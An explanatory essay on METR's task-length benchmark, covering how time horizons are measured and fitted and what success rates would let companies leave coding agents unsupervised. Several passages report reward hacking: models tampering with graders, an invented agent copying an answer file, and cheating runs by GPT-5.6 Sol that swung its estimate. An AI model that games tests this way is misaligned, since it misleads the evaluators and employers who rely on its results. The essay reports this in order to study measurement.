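# Do task-length benchmarks show that software engineers can be replaced?

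## The claim and the steps it depends on

A task-length benchmark rates an AI system by the length of the software tasks it can finish, measured by how long a skilled person would take to do them. The best-known one comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) reports that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the best model could finish tasks of about 30 seconds on this benchmark. In February 2026, METR put Anthropic's newest model above 14 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the strongest models were finishing tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

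Many people conclude from that curve that companies will soon not need software engineers if an AI agent can finish software tasks that take a person a day or more. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, some chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace, according to the same article.

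The most widely repeated prediction came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. He suggested that AI models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do, end to end, a window that closes in January 2027. *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do* (Rahul M, 2026) includes the remark's opening words, "I think… I don't know…", which Fortune (2026) left out. IBTimes UK's headline, *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year*, changed the meaning further by turning a guess about what a model could do into a prediction about an occupation.

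In June 2026, Christian Klein, who runs SAP, Europe's largest software company, spoke more directly about jobs. He saw a chance that in three to four years there would be "actually no one developing software inside SAP any more", according to Human Resources Director's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI* (2026). In the same interview, he said SAP's total workforce need not shrink, because it would want more data scientists, as well as product managers who can build software by describing it in plain language. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, responded to Amodei's remark by advising developers to start considering alternatives, according to Turkovic (2026).

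The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the prediction. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they argue that there is already enough evidence to dismiss the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI passes some threshold of ability. They also give a reason, which they credit to Aaron Levie, to discount what chief executives say on the subject. An executive can now build a quick prototype alone, but never sees the 90% of the work that turns it into a product. Amodei's company also sells coding agents. Neither point makes the executives' predictions wrong, but both make them weaker evidence of what will happen.

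### Agents, benchmarks and the engineer's job

An AI agent consists of a language model (a program that learned to produce text and code from very large amounts of both) and a scaffold, a second program that gives the model tools and returns their output to it. An agent asked to fix a crash in an online shop might open the file that handles payments, change a line, run the shop's tests, read the error message, and change another line. It continues until it submits a solution or reaches a limit on time or computation. With a chatbot that only answers questions, the person asking has to take all of these steps.

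A task-length benchmark requires a fixed set of tasks, called the task suite, and a measure of how long each one takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and records their times. It then runs agents on the same tasks, uses a program to judge whether each attempt succeeds, and estimates the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. This length is the agent's 50% time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes the time horizon as a way to express AI ability in units that people can interpret. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. An agent usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that would take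 a person a full working day, and it may finish in an hour or two.

Writing code is only part of what a software engineer does. In *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026), the developer Laurie Voss lists the work that follows: reviewing and testing the code, finding and fixing bugs, deploying the program, monitoring it, and keeping it running as use grows. Before any code exists, someone has to decide what the program should do and for whom. Narayanan and Kapoor call the whole process a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" and argue that AI compresses the middle layer. Much of an engineer's value also lies in knowledge that no task description contains, such as why the team abandoned an earlier design or which customer relies on a feature that looks like a mistake.

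### Three meanings of "replaceable"

People who say that AI will replace engineers may mean quite different things, and evidence for one of them often gets used for another.

The weakest claim is that engineers work faster. An extreme case is Boris Cherny, who works on the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic. In January 2026 he said he had shipped 22 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) one day and 27 the day before, with the company's model Claude writing every line (Fortune, 2026). That is strong evidence that an engineer can stop typing code. It is no evidence that Anthropic could do without an engineer, because Cherny still shipped the changes.

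A stronger meaning of "replaced" is that a company needs fewer engineers for the same output. Suppose coding takes two days of an engineer's five-day week and agents cut that to one. The engineer now does a week's work in four days, so four engineers can do what five did before. Coding is twice as fast, but the company needs only a fifth fewer engineers, not half, because the other three days of work did not change.

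In the strongest sense, "replaced" means that a company needs no engineers at all. Speeding up the work cannot achieve this while some part of it still requires an engineer. Klein's forecast for SAP sounds like this version, but it keeps product managers who produce software by instructing AI. Whether they are software engineers under a new title is partly a question of definition, and a forecast of "no developers" could technically come true while people with much the same knowledge keep doing much of the same work.

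None of the three settles how many engineers will have jobs. The number of engineers that companies employ equals the amount of software they produce multiplied by the number of engineers needed per unit of software. If companies need half as many engineers per unit but produce twice as much software, they employ the same number of engineers.

### Six steps from the benchmark to the conclusion

The argument takes six steps to get from "the time horizon is now a week" to "companies will employ fewer software engineers", or none at all. People who make the argument in a sentence or two usually state only the first and the last.

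1. Agents succeed, at some stated rate, at tasks of length X in the benchmark's suite. Benchmark measurements bear on this directly.
2. They would succeed about as often at real work of length X. Evidence comes from people who grade agents' code in place of automatic tests, from controlled trials with working developers, and from AI companies' records of how their own staff use agents.
3. The success rate is high enough, or checking the results is cheap enough, for a company to leave agents alone with the work. What matters here is how agents do at success rates well above 50%, and how much time people spend finding and repairing failures.
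4. An engineer's job consists of such tasks. Tests on whole projects, and on work that calls for judgement, show how far this holds.
5. Whatever remains of the job does not need an engineer. Economic theory has long dealt with jobs in which machines take over some parts and leave others.
6. Employers would then employ fewer engineers. Employment data can show whether they have begun to, and forecasts try to put dates on the whole sequence.

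Only the strongest meaning of "replaceable", that no engineer is needed at all, requires steps 1 to 5 all to hold in full. For engineers to work faster, agents only have to be useful on some real tasks, and their work can't take too much effort to check. For a company to need fewer engineers for the same output, agents must reduce the total time needed to finish software, but people can still do the hard parts.

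### METR's three reasons

METR says that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, and it gives three reasons.

The people who set METR's times are capable but new to each task, so an eight-hour horizon describes what a new hire or a freelancer could do in eight hours. Someone who already knows the project would often need much less time for the same work, so the horizon does not represent eight hours of that person's working day, and the X in step 2 is smaller than the X in step 1.

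Another is the range of tasks. METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR expects horizons to differ greatly between fields. This matters a good deal for claims about lawyers or accountants, but much less for claims about software engineers, whose field the suite covers.

METR's remaining reason is that most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks that a program can score. Jobs involve dealing with other people, and often no algorithm can test whether the work succeeded. METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work. It reports that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their measured performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Of the three reasons, this one weakens the inference about engineers the most, because it affects both the move from the suite to real work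 (step 2) and the assumption that the job consists of such tasks (step 4).

All three concern what the number means, so they would apply even to an eighty-hour horizon. Still, an agent that could do eighty hours of a newcomer's work might well be able to do many of the tasks that an experienced engineer finishes in a day.

### Where the disagreement lies

Most participants in the debate accept that agents have improved very fast on benchmark tasks. They disagree about different later steps in the argument, so they often talk past each other.

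The writer Ramez Naam disputes the step from benchmark tasks to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that, at an 80% success rate, horizons projected from benchmark scores are more than thirty times longer than those OpenAI and Google found on work inside their own companies. The size of that gap depends on how Naam converts a general index of benchmark scores into task lengths. Critics have objected to the index and raised the possibility that some of the in-house tasks are impossible. Other evidence supports the direction of the gap, since OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more checkable tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

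Whether agents could be left to do the work alone is a separate dispute. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stresses in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the famous figure is for 50% success, "Not 100 or 99 or even 90". The programmer Thorsten Ball takes the other side in *What I believe about the future of software development* (2026), saying that line-by-line code review is already dead because people will not find a fault in a model's code in any reasonable time. They may find no faults because there are hardly any, in which case a company can safely stop looking. Or the faults may have become too hard to spot, in which case the company has lost its check while the faults remain. Only the first reading supports step 3. Ball's personal example, 900 lines of code for a small hardware device that ran perfectly at the first attempt, does not show which reading holds for a bank's payment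 system.

Ball nevertheless expects the craft of building software to matter more than ever, with most bugs coming from people who asked for the wrong thing. This denies step 5, since somebody has to know what to ask for. Voss grants the optimists even more, assuming that agents, now mediocre at testing, deployment and the rest, will learn all of it, but still expects work for people who can figure out what users want. That forecast also assumes that there is no upper limit to the amount of software the world needs. Better benchmarks cannot settle whether that is true, and Voss concedes that readers who doubt it will probably think the profession doomed.

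Job cuts do not settle the question in the way headlines suggest, either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% said they had made large headcount cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% said they had done so because of AI already in use. Employers can evidently act on step 6 before anyone has established steps 2 to 5. When a company cuts engineers and names AI as the cause, the cut may show only what its managers believe, or want investors to believe, and not whether agents can do the work.

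For the same reason, a gap in the argument leaves its conclusion open. Suppose step 2 fails, and today's agents do much worse on real work than on benchmark tasks of the same length. The time horizon then gives little support to the prediction that companies will stop needing engineers. The prediction could still come true, because agents might improve on messy work too, and there are signs that they can. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models had designed for them useful, but rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Showing that engineers will keep their jobs would also require evidence beyond the weaknesses of a benchmark.

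## How task length is measured

Step 1 of the argument, that agents succeed at tasks of a given length, rests mostly on one procedure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks and 13 AI models released since 2019. METR enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026, named the new version Time Horizon 1.1, and updated its measurements again on 20 November 2026.

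### The tasks

The 66 shortest tasks in the original suite take people between one and thirty seconds. One is to pick which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 tasks came from HCAST, a collection of programming, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven eight-hour research problems came from RE-Bench. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster on a graphics chip. Kwa and colleagues thought a task had to take about an hour before it could count as an economically valuable project in its own right.

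Each task consists of written instructions, usually some starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the submitted solution. METR also wants each task to be one coherent piece of work. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

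Automatic grading excludes work that a program can't check, which Naam calls a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, conceded much of the point in a METR note on the method's limits, nine months after the paper. AI companies train their models on exercises that a program can grade, so any task that METR can grade automatically resembles the models' training. To avoid any overestimate of the models, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the companies do, which Kwa calls hard. METR also tends to build tasks that current models fail but might manage in a year or two, and Kwa accepts that this could bias the selection too.

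### Timing people

METR asks professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. The resulting time for each task is its human baseline.

METR's baseline for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. With n attempts, METR multiplies the times together and takes the nth root. If three people finish a task in two, four and eight hours, the product is 64 and its cube root is four, so the baseline is four hours. The ordinary average would be four hours and forty minutes. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less, and Kwa estimates that switching to the ordinary average would lengthen the baselines by about 25%.

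METR leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes people. Only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST tasks succeeded. If someone gives up after ten hours, the task would have taken them longer than that, so dropping the attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. Kwa defends the choice by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

According to Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and used an expert's estimate instead. Where METR did time people, it typically had about four attempts per task.

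The people METR timed were also newcomers to the work. To estimate how much difference that makes, Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the code's maintainers on a small set of pull requests from METR's own code bases. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Agents' results on these pull requests fitted the agents' measured time horizons when Kwa and colleagues measured task length by the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for longer work, a task that takes a newcomer a 40-hour week would take a maintainer between about two hours and one working day.

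### Running the agents and fitting the curve

METR first tests a new model on a small separate set of tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes avoidable faults. It then runs the model six times independently on every task in the main suite, limiting the time and computation for each run. When a task is scored on a scale, METR sets a threshold for success.

The staff also look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the grader. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people flag others by hand, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score.

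All this produces a long list of successes and failures, each paired with a human time. METR summarises the list for each agent with a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. If $p$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, the formula is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

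The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. $\alpha$ is higher for more capable agents, and $\beta$ sets how much the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. METR fits the curve by choosing the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, such as crosswords of different sizes, so that one kind of puzzle does not dominate the fit.

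At a 50% chance of success, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80%, the odds are four to one, so the time horizon is $t = 2^{(\alpha - \ln 4)/\beta}$.

### A worked example

Suppose a suite has only six tasks and an agent makes six runs at each. These data are invented.

| Task | Human time | Successful runs out of six |
|---|---|---|
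| A | 1 hour | 6 |
| B | 1 hour | 4 |
| C | 4 hours | 6 |
| D | 4 hours | 0 |
| E | 16 hours | 2 |
| F | 16 hours | 0 |

The agent succeeds in 10 of 12 runs on the one-hour tasks, 6 of 12 on the four-hour tasks and 2 of 12 on the sixteen-hour tasks. Its odds of success are five to one, even, and one to five. Each fourfold increase in task length divides the odds by five, so the formula fits these totals exactly, with $\alpha$ about 1.61 and $\beta$ about 0.80 when $t$ is in hours. The 50% time horizon is four hours and the 80% time horizon is about 73 minutes. Real results don't line up this neatly, so the fit finds the curve that comes closest to them.

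Suppose the agent had found the answer file and copied it in four of the six runs on task F. The table counts those runs as failures. If METR counted them as successes, the agent would have passed 6 of 12 runs at sixteen hours, and refitting the curve would put the 50% horizon at about ten hours, two and a half times as long, even though the agent's behavior was the same.

The 80% horizon moves the other way, falling from 73 minutes to about 44, although the agent did no worse on any task. Better results on long tasks flatten the whole curve, including the part that covers short tasks, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. Kwa warns about this effect and does not treat the 80% figure as an independent measurement. In 2025, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. When METR first measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported a 50% horizon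 of about fourteen and a half hours, nearly fourteen times as long as the 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes.

### What a 50% success rate looks like

The invented agent has a four-hour horizon, but it always solved one four-hour task, C, and never solved the other, D, instead of solving each about half the time. Real agents often behave like this. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

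Fithian and Nguyen found the same pattern across the whole data set. If each run succeeded independently with the probability the fitted curve predicts, an agent's runs on a given task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%.

The agent tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so running it again will often not help. But a manager who learns which kinds of task it can do could assign it only those, and it would then fail far less than half the time. The benchmark does not show how easily people can learn to predict which tasks the agent can do. How reliable the agent would need to be before a company stopped checking its work is a separate question.

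### Other kinds of work

METR applied its method to other fields and found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. Horizons for visual computer use, where an agent operates programs by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models processed images poorly. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes, whereas its horizon on METR's software tasks was about two hours.

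A time horizon is informative only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR found little relation between task length and difficulty for AI in tasks that involve understanding video, and Fithian and Nguyen cite research by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Differences between kinds of software work matter more for predictions about engineers. On OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, a task's price did not correlate with how often OpenAI's models succeeded. Price should roughly track hours of engineering work, and Kwa says he still does not know why it didn't correlate with success. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect,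 but Cotra thought that agents already had horizons above a hundred hours on such precisely specified work, when their measured horizon was about twelve hours. So an agent may have quite different horizons on two software projects that would take a person equally long.

### The record from 2019 to 2026

METR gives a 95% confidence interval for most of its estimates. It resamples task families, tasks and runs at random many times, refits the curve each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks were included in the suite, but not for every error in the human times.

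| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

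The GPT-2 figure comes from the original version of the benchmark. METR (2026) published the next four with Time Horizon 1.1, and Cotra reported the last in March 2026. In the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues estimated that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Growth has been faster since then. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in March 2025 to Faisal's 40-hour working week in November 2026 takes about 5.6 doublings, or one every 3.6 months.

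The full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and some open-ended tasks that require judgement. The models were still improving exponentially on the tasks that a program can check.

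### Why the long end became unstable

By early 2026, METR's test had nearly become too easy to measure the best agents. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less. To help with this, Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering its upper limit from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Opus 4.6 was released less than three months after Opus 4.5. The suite had 19 tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

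Locating an S-shaped curve requires failures as well as successes. When an agent fails only a handful of tasks, those few results determine where the curve crosses 50%, and a slightly different handful would give a very different answer. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite.

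METR knows least about how long people take on those long tasks, which matter most for evaluating the newest models. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

Because there is so little data on long tasks, details of the fit can noticeably change the estimates. On 3 March 2026, METR announced that it had corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted numbers from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about fourteen and a half hours to about twelve. That change is small compared with the confidence interval, but larger than many of the differences between models that people argue about.

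Cheating can move the estimate much further. In June 2026, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. As in the invented example above, a few disputed runs on the longest tasks can shift the whole curve. Neither end of the range is obviously right, because cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model can do the work. Cheating is a separate problem for employers, since an agent that games a grader may also game a company's tests.

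Adding longer tasks relieves the shortage but creates other problems. In October 2026, a month before METR's update, Fithian and Nguyen thought it would be hard to extend the benchmark past its longest tasks, which were about 30 hours. They also warned that human time might not track difficulty for longer tasks as it has for shorter ones.

Cotra doubts that very long tasks exist in the same sense as short ones. Two people can hardly share the debugging of one failing test, because each action depends on the last, but a month-long project usually splits into parts, and the quickest way to finish it may be to give the parts to different people. If large projects always split cleanly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since splitting a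 six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months, but it might work for many software projects. If so, going from a week to a month would be a smaller step than going from an hour to a day, and the horizon would understate what agents could do with large projects.

### What survives errors in the level

Critics had complained about thin data well before the benchmark saturated. The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours, but solved none of the six tasks between two and four hours. The fitted curve smoothed out this drop and gave a horizon of about an hour. One more success on a longer task could have changed that estimate noticeably.

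Kwa accepts most of this. Under the original version, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR meant that interval to be taken seriously, and Kwa had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half. But Kwa argues that the growth rate matters more than any single horizon and is much harder to get wrong. If every human time in the suite were twice as long, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even errors that grow with task length would not change the doubling time much. It makes little difference to the trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

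*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, largely supports Kwa. ErnestScribbler treated the human times as uncertain and reran METR's calculations. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed a good deal more. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR drops, raised them by 28% to 47%, so METR's practice makes agents look weaker than they are.

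The growth rate is less secure when other choices change. The same January 2026 revision left the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days, but cut it from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. METR attributes the difference to the mix of tasks, which it had changed without a rigid selection rule. Horizons have grown exponentially under all of these choices, but the doubling time depends on the starting year and the task suite.

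Fithian and Nguyen found a different weakness when they dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time and fitted the relation from the data. Difficulty for the models barely rose as human time went from about two minutes to thirty. A model that moved from a three-minute to a thirty-minute horizon therefore improved much less than one that moved from thirty minutes to five hours, although both jumps look the same on METR's chart. Yet when they estimated each model's general ability without converting it into minutes, and rescaled the result, they got almost exactly METR's trend. This suggests that the chart tracks real improvement well, but that the minutes and hours on its axis are less trustworthy.

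In a forecast of when agents will reach a certain level, an error in the measured level only shifts the predicted date. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts it by about four months, and even the 18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers shifts it by about fifteen. Kwa's defence works well for that purpose. It is much less help to a manager deciding this month whether an agent can take over two days of a particular engineer's work, because that decision depends on the level itself.

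Errors in task lengths could still affect the growth rate. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR mostly guessed the lengths of its longest tasks, so a consistent mistake in those guesses would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a related worry about the tasks METR did time. If stronger people tended to attempt the harder tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short, and METR would have understated both the newest models' horizons and the speed of recent progress. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

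## What success rate would leaving agents alone require?

Step 3 of the argument holds only if companies can leave agents alone with the work. METR's headline horizon is for 50% success, and few companies would ship code without reviewing it at that success rate. The relevant figure is the horizon at a higher success rate, and how much higher depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily somebody can spot it.

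### How the horizon shrinks

Two horizons, at 50% and 80%, are enough to reconstruct the S-shaped curve that METR fits for an agent. The agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{b}}, \qquad b = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(h_{50}/h_{80})}$$

where $h_{50}$ and $h_{80}$ are the two horizons and $b$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Its $b$ is about 0.56, and the curve gives these horizons:

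| Required success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 90% | 14 minutes |
| 95% | nearly 4 minutes |
| 99% | 11 seconds |

The top two rows resemble Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, calculated from the figures in Alexander Barry's March 2026 note for METR.

The bottom row is hard to believe. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, made the same extrapolation for the best model of early 2025, which had horizons of about an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, and got a 99% horizon of under a minute (36 seconds by the formula). If that result and the bottom row were both right, agents would have become worse at very short tasks while their 50% horizon grew twelvefold. It is much more likely that the curve is wrong for very short tasks.

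In METR's note on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa says that researchers cannot fit 99% horizons with the present benchmark. Kwa would like a more flexible curve than one with two parameters, but the benchmark has too few tasks to fit many more.

METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. In a note, Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Putting these new horizons into the formula gives a 99% horizon of nearly four minutes, about twenty times the figure in the table.

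The choice of curve matters as much. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use to model time to failure. The Weibull fitted better for seven of 14 language models, and METR's curve for the other seven. Yet the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, according to Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord, an Oxford researcher, slightly prefers the Weibull but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

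More data would help only if almost none of the tasks were broken. If 2% are broken, for example because the grader rejects correct solutions, even a perfect agent can score at most 98%, and every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, while METR's whole suite has 228. With 50 tasks in a band, an agent that fails 3% of the time would pass them all about one time in five.

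### When delegating pays

Even a trustworthy 99% horizon would not tell a manager whether 99% is necessary. That depends on what people do before and after the agent runs. A simple model counts the hours:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ | Doing the task oneself | 8 hours |
| $S$ | Specifying the task for the agent | 0.5 hours |
| $V$ | Checking the result | 1 hour |
| $R$ | Redoing the task after the check catches a failure | 8 hours |
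| $L$ | Loss from a failure that the check misses | 100 hours |

If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and the check misses a share $u$ of its failures, delegating takes on average

$$S + V + (1-p)\,[(1-u)R + uL]$$

hours, and it pays when this is less than $H$.

If the check catches every failure, the total is $1.5 + 8(1-p)$ hours, which is less than eight whenever $p$ is above about 0.19. An agent that fails four times out of five is therefore still worth trying. If the check misses a fifth of the failures, the average failure adds 26.4 hours instead of eight, and the break-even success rate rises to about 0.75.

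The hypothetical agent with the 12-hour horizon succeeds at eight-hour tasks about 56% of the time, which is between these two thresholds. Delegating such a task takes the engineer about five hours instead of eight with a perfect check, but more than 13 hours with the leaky one.

Leaving the agent alone means dropping the check, so every failure loses 100 hours. On average, this takes less time than doing the work by hand once $p$ passes 92.5%. But keeping the check saves time until $p$ reaches about 98.6%, because it takes one hour and turns four out of five 100-hour losses into eight-hour repairs. Kwa, who used no such model, wrote that tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating when reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify.

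The required success rate rises with the loss from a missed failure. If a missed failure loses the company only 16 hours, perhaps because the program is an internal tool that a colleague can fix, the company can stop checking once the agent succeeds about 84% of the time. If it loses the company 1,000 hours, the company should keep checking until the success rate reaches about 99.9%. An agent could therefore be safe to leave alone with a team's dashboards but not with its payment system, even if it were equally good at both.

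Describing a task precisely enough and recognising a wrong result are also part of an engineer's work, and in software both usually take knowledge of the system. Even if the agent never failed, an engineer who kept checking it would spend an hour and a half on each eight-hour task. One engineer could then do the work of about five on tasks like this one, so the same amount of software would take far fewer engineers, though it would still take some.

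The model treats a failed attempt as worthless, although an engineer can often repair one faster than starting again, and it leaves out the time spent waiting for the agent. It also assumes that people get the task right, which overstates the success rate agents need. Ho notes that METR's human testers succeeded on only about half of the hour-long tasks, though partly because they lacked the right expertise or had a financial incentive to give up early. If an engineer's own version has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that leads to 100 hours of extra work, the break-even success rate with the leaky check falls from 75% to about 62%.

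If the hypothetical agent's 50% horizon doubled to 24 hours and $b$ stayed the same, its success rate on eight-hour tasks would rise only from 56% to 65%. With a perfect check, that would save the engineer about 44 minutes out of five hours. Kwa warns that the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take more work to fix. If each took ten hours to redo instead of eight, the gain would disappear. To estimate real time savings from horizons, Kwa says, researchers need records of how long people spend prompting agents, waiting for them, checking their output and writing code themselves.

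### Cheaper checks and more attempts

Checking the agent's work more carefully catches more failures but takes longer. Suppose the engineer spends three hours on the check instead of one and misses only 5% of failures instead of 20%. Delegating the eight-hour task to the hypothetical agent then takes about nine hours instead of 13, which is still longer than doing the task without the agent.

Good automatic checks avoid this trade-off. A compiler finds certain errors in seconds, and a thorough set of tests can find many more while the engineer does something else. In the model, such checks bring both $V$ and $u$ close to zero, so even a fairly unreliable agent becomes useful. Software is better suited to automatic checking than most fields. Marcus expects current AI techniques to work best in areas such as coding and mathematics, where formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a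 result meets its specification, can apply. But tests and proofs cover only what someone has specified, so a program can pass every test and still do something its users don't want.

When checking takes little effort, an agent can also retry. If it succeeds half the time, independently on each attempt, it has a 94% chance of at least one success in four attempts, and a test program can pick out the successful one. Real agents gain less because their failures tend to repeat. METR found mixed results on a third of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, and retries could help only with those. If GPT-5 solves those half the time, four attempts raise its success rate on all tasks near its horizon from 50% to about 65%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 67%. Delegation with the leaky check needs 75%.

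Another measure shows the same dependence between runs. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. The ordinary 50% horizon is on average about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. If runs were independent, it would be about five times as long for an agent whose 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. This dependence makes agents more predictable than their headline success rate suggests.

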